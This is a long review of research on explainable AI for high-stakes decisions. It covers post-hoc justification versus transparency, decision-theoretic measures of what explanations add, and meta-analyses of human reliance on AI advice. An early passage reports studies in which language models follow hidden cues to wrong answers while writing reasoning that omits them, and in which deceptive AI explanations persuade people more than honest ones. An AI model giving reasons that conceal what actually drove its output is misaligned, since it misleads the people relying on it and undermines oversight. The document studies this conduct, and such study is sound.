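The second model generates arguments for every recommendation, including the wrong ones, and people may believe these arguments. Defenders of justifiability answer that a sound argument still justifies a decision, even if people are bad at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They also want developers to make the first model as reliable as possible, so that there are fewer wrong recommendations to defend. They point out that people are better at finding mistakes in others' reasoning than in their own, which is why journals use peer review. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim, a bad inference or an omission, and an expert has a chance of catching it.

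Language models can justify an answer without mentioning what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0, on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. They added misleading cues to the prompts, for example by arranging worked examples so that the correct option was always "A". The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer and wrote out reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the cue. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

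Another of their tests resembles Sam's case. The researchers described two people from different social groups, with a weak piece of evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence. The models sometimes gave the stereotyped answer both times, citing whichever piece of evidence supported it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

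These results show that models can argue for a wrong answer without being asked to deceive anyone, and that it is unsafe to treat fluent reasoning as a sign that nothing improper influenced the output. They do not refute the two-model proposal, which included no guarantee that the reasons would be faithful.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people, some of whom saw a model's explanation of why a news headline was true or false. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and a wrong verdict misled people more when an explanation came with it. A tendency to think things over did not reliably protect them. However, people gave less credit to explanations whose stated reason did not support the conclusion.

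That last finding somewhat supports the claim that readers can catch bad inferences. The false claims and omissions are more worrying, because a reader has to know something about the subject to notice them. A doctor reading about her own patient is better able to notice them than a member of the public reading about a headline, so the experiment probably overstates the danger for experts with time to check. It may be a fair guide to what would happen if a bank sent such arguments to its applicants.

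Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also defend justification over explanation in *Justifiability and AI*, but hold that people should generally write the justifications. In their view, facts alone cannot settle which ethical principle should take priority, so a model trained on facts cannot settle it either. A model could learn what most people believe is right, but most people can be wrong, as they were when slavery had wide support.

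Babic and colleagues illustrate this kind of choice with a queue for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, a black patient, is number 57. His place is hard to defend by looking at who benefits. If the hospital had drawn lots, it could defend the same queue on the ground that everyone had an equal chance. Babic and colleagues think that drawing lots might be acceptable for urgent vaccines in short supply, but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. A second model that wrote to Tom would have to apply one of these standards, and it could write an equally fluent letter based on either.

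### When the actual grounds matter

Babic and colleagues take their main analogy from American appeal courts, which review a trial judge's stated reasons without asking what actually led her to the decision. Researchers still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because they trust its trials and the institutions that approved it.

They allow an exception. If the trial judge took a bribe, the appeal judge would want to know, however good the written reasons were. They treat this as an extreme case, but it shows that an improper ground can be a reason to set aside a decision even when its written justification is sound. Racial discrimination is a more common example. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and an applicant who suspects that her bank did so needs to know why it refused her, not just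 whether it could have refused her for a better reason. The EU's Court of Justice has tied the right to an explanation to the procedure and principles "actually applied".

Defenders of the two-model proposal say Dave could not object to his recommendation because the system used his ethnicity, since palliative care is still right for him. He might change his priorities when he found out, but they compare this to changing them because of a coin toss. They are right about Dave, whose best treatment depends on his own values. Sam's case is different, because one standard the bank's decision has to meet is that it doesn't judge him by his race.

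Another argument for knowing a system's actual grounds concerns the person who makes the decision. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the worry that nobody is morally responsible when a system's output leads to harm. A person in the loop can fill this gap, but only if they know enough about what they are doing. Baum and colleagues conclude that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, preferably in terms of the reasons that would have moved a person who decided on the same considerations. They support this conclusion with a case in which the person and the system disagree.

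Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, make a related argument about knowledge. Many philosophers think that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, which they call the safety condition. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock does not know the time, because a minute later the same method would have misled her. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system is in a similar position. Even if he has good evidence that the system is reliable, his belief about a particular patient could, from his position, easily be false, so he does not know that it is true.

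Defenders of justifiability say that both arguments support their own view. Susan can take responsibility for Dave's treatment if she understands why it is right, they argue, and learning about the model's proxies would not give her this understanding. They also compare two equally reliable mechanics, one of whom refunds customers when a repair fails. People trust her more because she answers for her work, and a doctor who can assess the reasons for a treatment is better able to answer for it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) claims much the same benefit for transparency, because doctors who can see how a model reached its judgement can assess its reasons as they would a colleague's and correct their own beliefs.

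Whether a justification is enough depends on what the doctor can check without the model. Susan can ask Dave about food, and his answer gives her a secure basis for the decision regardless of what the first model did. A radiologist who reads that a shadow has irregular edges can check this by looking at the shadow. But if a network detects a disease from a pattern that no human can see, a second model's argument from visible features may have nothing to do with the finding. The radiologist then needs either a faithful account of what the network detected or another test.

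### What opacity does to the final decision

Buijsman argues for explanations on the basis of the quality of the results, which matters most to people who care only about accuracy. In high-stakes settings a person usually uses the system's output to make the decision, so a more accurate system improves the results only if that person relies on it appropriately.

He cites experiments in which this did not happen. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from software that was 86% accurate. Participants got 55.5% right without the software and 53.9% with it, because when they disagreed with it they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters software to help assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

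Explanations may not have helped. Buijsman admits that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, and suggests that they failed because they did not make the systems easier to understand. He sees more promise in a study by Spatola, who gave people a chatbot to help them with reasoning puzzles. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped.

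In a puzzle, however, an explanation is useful because it shows the reader why the answer is right, and it can do this without reporting how the chatbot reached that answer. Studies like Spatola's therefore support giving people reasons they can check, as defenders of justifiability want, but they are weak evidence for making the model transparent.

Buijsman's second argument, about correcting mistakes, is better evidence for transparency. An applicant may accept all the facts in her file and still dispute the reasoning, which she can do only if she knows what it was. If a second model invented the reasons she was given, she may refute them without addressing the cause of the error, and the first model will make the same mistake with the next applicant.

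Developers have the same difficulty. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but the causes of most errors are less obvious. Buijsman concedes that his hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to change a network except retrain it. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results in practice despite these problems, there is no objection to it based on results.

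### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected, because a result may need an explanation, depending on the harm it can do, but the process behind it does not. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. He doesn't require her to be explicable in general, and he thinks nobody should require that of an AI system.

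If Robbins is right, many uses of machine learning need no explanation. A bank's fraud detector blocks a card until the customer confirms the payment, so a mistake is annoying but quickly corrected. Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot make things worse, because an operator whose software misses a case is no worse off than one without software. In a footnote he mentions the concern that operators may come to rule out cardiac arrest whenever the software gives no alert, and the recruiters who stopped paying attention make this concern hard to dismiss.

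Babic and colleagues present their theory as a way to do what Robbins suggests, since a justification concerns the decision and not the entity that made it. But Robbins wants to know which considerations actually contributed to the result. If software labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he turns out to be dangerous, the label is correct, but in Robbins's view the explanation does not justify it. He thinks a judge should be able to see the actual reason and reject it. On this point Robbins is closer to Baum and colleagues than to the defenders of justifiability.

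Robbins's best-known argument is a dilemma that he names after the novel *Catch-22*. To use an explanation of a loan refusal, a person has to know which considerations are acceptable, for example that the ratio of debt to savings may count and height may not. But a bank that already knows the acceptable considerations could write them into an ordinary program, and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

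Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and still need machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This is a good reply to the claim that machine learning would be redundant, but once the software has found the weights, the school can publish them as a two-input formula that anyone can follow. The example therefore supports learning an interpretable model from data, but not using a black box.

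Buijsman proposes a less restrictive rule, under which an opaque system can contribute to an important decision as long as people can explain the final decision without it. He describes software for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who can explain it from the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged the scan. An insurer can let software approve some claims and pass the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing a recommendation. The employee who rejects a claim can then give the customer reasons.

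Such arrangements still need checks on the opaque part. In Robbins's own example, software classifies photographs of moles, and a positive result leads to a biopsy, which can then support the diagnosis. He notes that the software performs poorly on patients with dark skin. A patient whose cancer it misses gets no biopsy, and so never receives a decision that anyone would think to explain. The hospital can find this fault only by testing the software on patients with different skin colours and comparing error rates.

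## How to measure what an explanation adds to a decision

Organisations often give decision-makers explanations in the hope of improving their decisions. To find out whether the decisions improve, researchers have to compare people who have an explanation with people who don't, and they need a standard for what counts as better. Many tests of explanations include neither this comparison nor a standard.

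### Why common tests fall short

Researchers commonly ask users how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system. They also test whether users can predict the model's output, or they score the explanation for faithfulness. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that such measures have little connection with what people use explanations for.

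Satisfaction is the easiest measure to rule out, because a doctor may find an explanation clear and helpful and still make the same decisions as before.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that we might follow a bank adviser we distrust because we see no better option, or trust an adviser and still reject one of their suggestions. People's reports of their own reliance are also a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. Even a perfect measure of trust would not be enough, because people can trust wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026),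 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that users may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

Researchers test whether people can predict a model's output by asking them to guess it for new cases. This is close to Selbst and Barocas's minimum test of understanding. But a doctor who notices that a model labels everyone over 60 "high-risk" can predict its output for those patients perfectly without knowing how many of them are ill.

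Researchers often score an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and checking how much the output changes. An explanation can score high and still be useless for the decision, for example when a heatmap marks the pixels that a network relied on but the radiologist sees nothing unusual there. Conversely, a warning that a model is right only 60% of the time for patients under 30 doesn't explain any single output, but it could prevent many bad decisions.

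Faithfulness still matters for finding faults and exposing improper grounds. But an explanation can score well on any of these measures without improving decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

### Describing the decision

Guo and colleagues propose to value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They borrow their method from statistical decision theory, and it requires researchers to specify four things:

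- the state, which is the unknown fact that matters to the decision, such as whether a patient is ill;
- the possible actions, such as doing a biopsy or not;
- the payoff, a number for each combination of action and state;
- the signal, which is everything the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the patient's features, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

Researchers also need to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, which they estimate from past cases.

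In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.5. With these scores, a biopsy is worth doing when the chance of illness is above 50%.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, a model labels 400 as high-risk, of whom 320 are ill, and 600 as low-risk, of whom 80 are ill. Someone who knows only that 400 of the 1,000 are ill has to make the same decision for every patient. Biopsies for all would score 400 and biopsies for none would score 500, so the best possible score without information about individual patients is 500. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline.

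The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal agent who sees each patient's features, knows how often patients with those features are ill, and always picks the action with the higher expected payoff. Here the only feature is the risk group. The agent biopsies all 400 high-risk patients, scoring 320, and none of the others, scoring another 300. The total of 620 is the highest expected score for anyone who knows only the risk group.

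### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo and colleagues, ICML 2026) defines a value for each of three questions. The first is whether the task contains useful information that an explanation could help reveal. The second is whether this information goes beyond what people already use. The third is whether giving people the explanation improves their decisions.

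The theoretic value of explanation is the benchmark minus the baseline. In the example it is 120, or 0.12 per patient. It depends on the decision and the features and is the same for every explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they design an explanation. If it is close to zero, they should look for a different task.

The human-complementary value is the part of the available gain that the information in people's own decisions cannot provide. Suppose a doctor, working without an explanation, biopsies 200 of the high-risk patients, picked at random. Of these, 160 are ill, so she scores 160 for them and 400 for the 800 patients she does not biopsy, a total of 560. To find the complementary value, Guo and colleagues give the ideal agent a list of her decisions without the risk groups and calculate the best score it could get. The patients she chose have an 80% chance of illness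 and the rest have a 30% chance, so the agent can do no better than copy her and score 560. The complementary value is 620 − 560 = 60.

The behavioural value is the change in people's actual scores when they receive the explanation. With an explanation, this doctor does biopsies on 300 of the high-risk patients, again picked at random. She scores 240 for the ill patients among them and 350 for the other 700 patients, a total of 590. The explanation raised her score by 30, out of a possible 60.

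| Who decides | Biopsies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent without information on individual patients | 0 | 500 |
| Doctor without an explanation | 200 | 560 |
| Doctor with an explanation | 300 | 590 |
| Ideal agent who knows each patient's risk group | 400 | 620 |

A real study would assign explanations to doctors at random, because a single doctor might improve with practice. A report that scores rose by 30 would be hard to interpret on its own, because the gain is only 5% of the doctor's earlier score but half of what any explanation could have achieved by helping her use the risk group.

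The complementary value can be misleading when people misuse what they know. In an extreme case, a doctor does biopsies on all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones. She scores only 280, but an ideal agent who saw her decisions would reverse them and score 620. The complementary value is therefore zero, even though an explanation that corrected her mistake would raise her score by 340. This is a reason to compare people's actual scores with the benchmark as well.

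People may also know things that the model doesn't. If the first doctor had examined the patients and picked 300 high-risk ones, 290 of whom were ill, she would have scored 640, which is above the supposed maximum. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether adding people's decisions to the model's inputs improves the ideal agent's score. If it does, the benchmark has to include the information in those decisions.

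The results depend heavily on the payoffs. Suppose that biopsies are more dangerous, so that the payoff for not doing one is 0.85. The best policy is then to do no biopsies, even on high-risk patients, and the theoretic value falls to zero. The explanation still leads the doctor to do 300 biopsies instead of 200, but this now lowers her score from 840 to 835. When researchers are unsure of the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis over a range of them and reporting the worst case.

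### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove a result that seems to count against explanations altogether. Their Proposition 1 concerns an explanation that software computes only from a case's features and the model's prediction. It states that such an explanation adds nothing to the expected score of an ideal agent who already has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

X stands for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation. R is the best expected score anyone can reach with the information in brackets.

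The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without learning more about the state, the first signal cannot be worth more than the second in any decision. An agent with the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so receiving it cannot raise the agent's score. It cannot lower the score either, because the agent can ignore it. In the example, an ideal agent who knows that a patient is in the high-risk group puts the chance of illness at 80%. If the software adds "the model predicts illness because this patient is high-risk", the agent still puts the chance at 80% and makes the same choice.

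By the same reasoning, the prediction itself is worthless to an ideal agent who has all of the model's inputs. This agent already knows how often illness occurs with every combination of features, which is what developers train a model to estimate. No doctor knows these frequencies, which is why hospitals buy models for their predictions.

The proposition therefore makes the strong assumptions that the agent has every feature the model uses, knows the probabilities and calculates without effort. A doctor who sees only a risk score and hasn't read the patient's notes can learn something from the explanation "recent weight loss raised the score". The proposition also doesn't cover an explanation that adds a new fact, such as a blood test that was not among the features. It concerns only the payoff of the decision, not whether an explanation helps someone give reasons or contest a result.

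When a person does have the features and the prediction, any benefit from such an explanation must come from a human limitation. Jessica Hullman, describing a paper she wrote with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline in a 2024 blog post, distinguishes four ways in which people fall short of the ideal agent. Each could explain why the doctor did biopsies on only half of the high-risk group:

- Prior loss: she starts with the wrong idea of how common the illness is, for example 10% of patients instead of 40%.
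- Receiver loss: she misses the relevant information, perhaps because the risk label is in small print.
- Updating loss: she sees the label but concludes that the chance of illness is 45% when it is 80%.
- Optimisation loss: she correctly believes that the chance is 80% and still picks the action with the lower expected payoff.

A heatmap that draws a doctor's attention to a shadow on a scan could reduce receiver loss. A statement that 80% of similar patients were ill could reduce updating loss. Guo and colleagues also suggest that people may compare an attribution with their own knowledge to judge whether a prediction is likely to be right. If a model's estimate rests mainly on a symptom that the doctor knows to be harmless, she has some reason to doubt it. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't make this comparison and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be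 correct.

A participant may be pursuing a different goal from the researchers. If the researchers don't tell participants how their decisions will be scored, they cannot distinguish a mistake from a disagreement about payoffs. Hullman and her co-authors looked at 35 studies that claimed to have found biased decisions, and only six had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

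### X-rays and reviews

Guo and colleagues demonstrate the framework with chest X-rays from a hospital database. The state was whether a patient had a heart problem, which they determined from two blood tests. They trained a model to predict this from the X-ray and produced four explanations of its predictions. Two were feature attributions from SHAP and LIME, the latter of which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Each of the other two showed a similar patient, one with the same predicted label and one with a different label.

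Images are difficult for the benchmark because no two X-rays are identical. An ideal agent that had seen each one with its answer could memorise the answers and get a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar X-rays and kept only groupings that worked about as well on cases they had set aside. The benchmark is therefore an estimate that depends on the grouping.

The theoretic value was about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so the task left room for explanations to help. An ideal agent who saw only the explanation, without the X-ray, would have gained much less. On their own, the similar patients were more informative than the attributions, but with any of the four explanations a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray.

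The demonstration provides weak evidence about human decisions. Nobody asked the radiologists to decide on biopsies, so Guo and colleagues used a rule-based program to infer decisions from findings in their reports, such as an enlarged heart. The complementary value was again about 0.12, which implies that the inferred decisions contained hardly any of the available information. This may reflect the program more than the radiologists' skill. No doctor saw the explanations, so the demonstration did not measure their behavioural value.

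To measure how explanations affect behaviour, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so the choice of words may have contributed little to the gain.

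In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of the explanations changed accuracy by more than about two points, and for beer some made it slightly worse. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the failure before the study began. That is plausible, but they knew the result when they did the analysis, and a correct prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

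### Appropriate reliance

The behavioural value measures how much decisions improved but not how people used the advice. To measure how people used it, Schemmer and colleagues ask participants for a first judgement, show them the advice, and then ask for a final decision. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, because when the two agree, no one can tell whether the participant relied on the advice or on their own judgement.

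When the participant starts out wrong and the advice is right, following it is correct AI reliance and rejecting it is under-reliance. When the participant starts out right and the advice is wrong, rejecting it is correct self-reliance and following it is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turn these four outcomes into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
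- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans with advice from software. In 55 cases her first judgement and the advice are both right, and in 5 they are both wrong. In 20 cases only the advice is right, and in the remaining 20 only her first judgement is. She never changes her mind when the advice agrees with her. The table compares her results without an explanation and with each of two explanations, A and B.

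| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI reliance | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Under-reliance | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct self-reliance | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Over-reliance | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| RAIR | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| RSR | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Advice followed in the 40 disagreements | 12 | 28 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions out of 100 | 79 | 79 | 85 |

With explanation A, the doctor follows advice she disagrees with more than twice as often as she did without an explanation, but she gets no more cases right. The explanation persuades her equally well whether the advice is right or wrong. With explanation B, she follows the advice only slightly more often than she did without an explanation, but she gets six more cases right because she is better at telling good advice from bad.

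Without her first judgements, we would overestimate how often she accepts right advice when she needs it. The advice was right in 75 cases, and in the "no explanation" column her final decision matches it in 63 of them, or 84%. In 55 of those 63 cases, she already had the right answer. Her first judgement was wrong in the other 20 cases where the advice was right, and she took the advice in 8 of them, or 40%.

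Some explanations raise one ratio but lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

Most workplaces don't ask people for a first judgement before showing them a recommendation, and people who have given one may cling to it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies people who see the recommendation from the start. Suppose software makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If these are the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong ones and overrides three right ones, only four are correct. The same amount of reliance can thus produce anything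 from 40% to 100% accuracy.

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. If 70% of recommendations are right, someone who can't tell which ones are right and follows half of them at random has an expected accuracy of 50%. If an explanation leads them to follow 90%, still at random, their expected accuracy rises to 66%, because most of the recommendations are right. Accepting every recommendation would raise it to 70%.

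*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gains are not evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Perfect scores on both ratios are not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a system's errors are random and can't be told apart from its correct outputs, the best policy is always to follow the person or the system, whichever is more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) allows for this by comparing people's results with the best possible combination of their own predictions and the system's recommendations. A doctor whose RSR is 40% may therefore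 be doing as well as anyone could with the information she has.

### What accuracy leaves out

An average can hide how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose that 80 of the doctor's 100 patients belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. With an explanation, she could make nine more correct decisions for the majority and three fewer for the minority, raising her total from 79 to 85. Her accuracy would rise from 80% to 91% for the majority but fall from 75% to 60% for the minority. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overrode more recommendations when the explanations highlighted features related to gender, and fewer when they highlighted only features relevant to the task. The explanations made people no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they affected the fairness of the decisions. Researchers need to report results for each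 group to detect such effects.

Reading explanations also takes time. If a caseworker spends 10 minutes on a claim and gets 79% right, she makes about 4.7 correct decisions an hour. If explanations raise her accuracy to 85% but each claim takes 15 minutes, she makes 3.4. The slower procedure may still be better where mistakes are serious, but a council with a long backlog also has to consider the claimants who are waiting. The payoffs in Guo and colleagues' medical example depend only on the action and the patient's condition, so researchers would have to subtract a penalty for the extra time separately.

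Two caseworkers can make the same correct decision and leave different records. One might record the payslips and the benefit rule she applied, while the other only copies in the model's attribution list. Both decisions would get the same accuracy score. Researchers could measure the difference by giving independent reviewers the files without the model's output and asking whether the recorded reasons support the decision under the rules.

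## How decision-makers respond to explanations in experiments

Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which some people see a model's advice with an explanation and others see only the advice. Explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others, but on average they make very little difference to how many decisions people get right.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 27 articles. In all of the studies, participants chose between fixed options, such as whether or not a borrower would repay a loan. Because the tasks differed, Haag converted each result into a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage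 points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means 5 more correct decisions in every 100.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
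| The same, example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People who received advice with an explanation did better than people who received advice alone, by 0.09, or about one extra correct decision in 100 in the example above. They did much better than people who had no help, but that difference also includes the effect of having the model's prediction.

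Even that figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which comes from weaknesses such as not reporting how researchers assigned people to groups, or dropping participants after the experiment began. Explanations added 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The 0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero.

Feature attributions are the only type of explanation with an interval entirely above zero. This is a poor reason to prefer them, because the intervals for the other types are wide and the differences between types are not statistically significant. Haag suspects that an explanation's effect depends on whether it fits the task. In one of the pooled experiments, people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level, and pictures of similar meals helped them notice when the model was wrong. In another,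 people predicted someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The model's predictions helped them, but rules explaining those predictions did not help further.

An earlier meta-analysis had reached nearly the same average from much less evidence. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine suitable articles and estimated the effect of adding explanations to advice at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in another study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. A hospital that tests an explanation on its own staff could therefore find clear harm or a clear benefit, despite the small average effect.

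Haag's sample also leaves out tasks in which people estimate a quantity, experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, and experiments that showed the explanation only after the decision, to help people learn for the next one. Haag dropped another eight articles because they lacked a standard deviation and his emails asking for it went unanswered. In some studies, the people who saw "advice alone" also saw how confident the model was, which may make explanations look less useful than they would if compared with the prediction alone. The analysis measures only accuracy, so it would miss any benefit from explanations that helped people work faster.

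### People and models together

A bank deciding whether to keep a loan officer in the procedure needs to know whether the officer and the model together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so they produced 370 effect sizes in total.

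In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.64 standard deviations. However, they did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explaining the model's output nor showing its confidence significantly changed either result, and the paper suggests that researchers spend less effort on both.

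The result depended much more on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% on their own and 90% with its help. They suggest this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

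This is a problem for anyone who hopes explanations will help people oversee a model that outperforms them. These people seem the least able to tell when the model is wrong, even though they would benefit most from knowing.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think that this view is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the participant's answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

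When people received explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they received both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that people can use explanations once they have learned from feedback when the AI is reliable. For instance, a loan officer might notice after 50 cases that the model tends to be wrong when its estimate rests mainly on a short employment history.

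The inference is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between the studies may explain the result. Organisations also cannot always get feedback. A caseworker who checks payslips soon learns whether the claim needed correcting, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

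### Explanations as a sign of competence

Although these averages are close to zero, the experiments suggest that explanations do affect people, often by making them more willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment to detect this. In earlier studies the models were usually far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with the model raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model and people were about equally accurate. In their main task, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. The model got 84% right, and people in a trial run had scored 87%.

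About 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations in the form of highlighted words. In one version, the software highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommended answer. In another, it highlighted words for both answers, and in a third it added words supporting the other answer only when the model was unsure. There was also a version in which a member of the research team chose the phrases to highlight. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right. They earned five cents for every correct answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right.

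People who worked alone got 82% right. Those who saw the model's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, which was better than either people or the model alone. Those who also saw highlighted words for the recommended answer got 88%. The highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects nearly cancelled out. The same thing happened with questions from the American law school admission test, for which the explanations were short written arguments. Phrases chosen by a person worked no better than those chosen by the software.

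Guo and colleagues analysed the beer and book reviews and found almost no new information in most of the explanations. This accounts for the lack of improvement, but not for the extra agreement with wrong advice. One possible reason for that agreement is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues did not test this directly, but participants' descriptions of how they had worked are consistent with it. Of the 138 people in the analysed sample who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, while 29 had used them to skim the text faster.

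The third task, with book reviews, was an exception. When the model was wrong, highlighting the words that supported its answer raised participants' accuracy by five points compared with showing confidence alone. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues think participants became wary after seeing it fail on obvious cases. Visible mistakes can apparently undo the impression of competence that an explanation creates.

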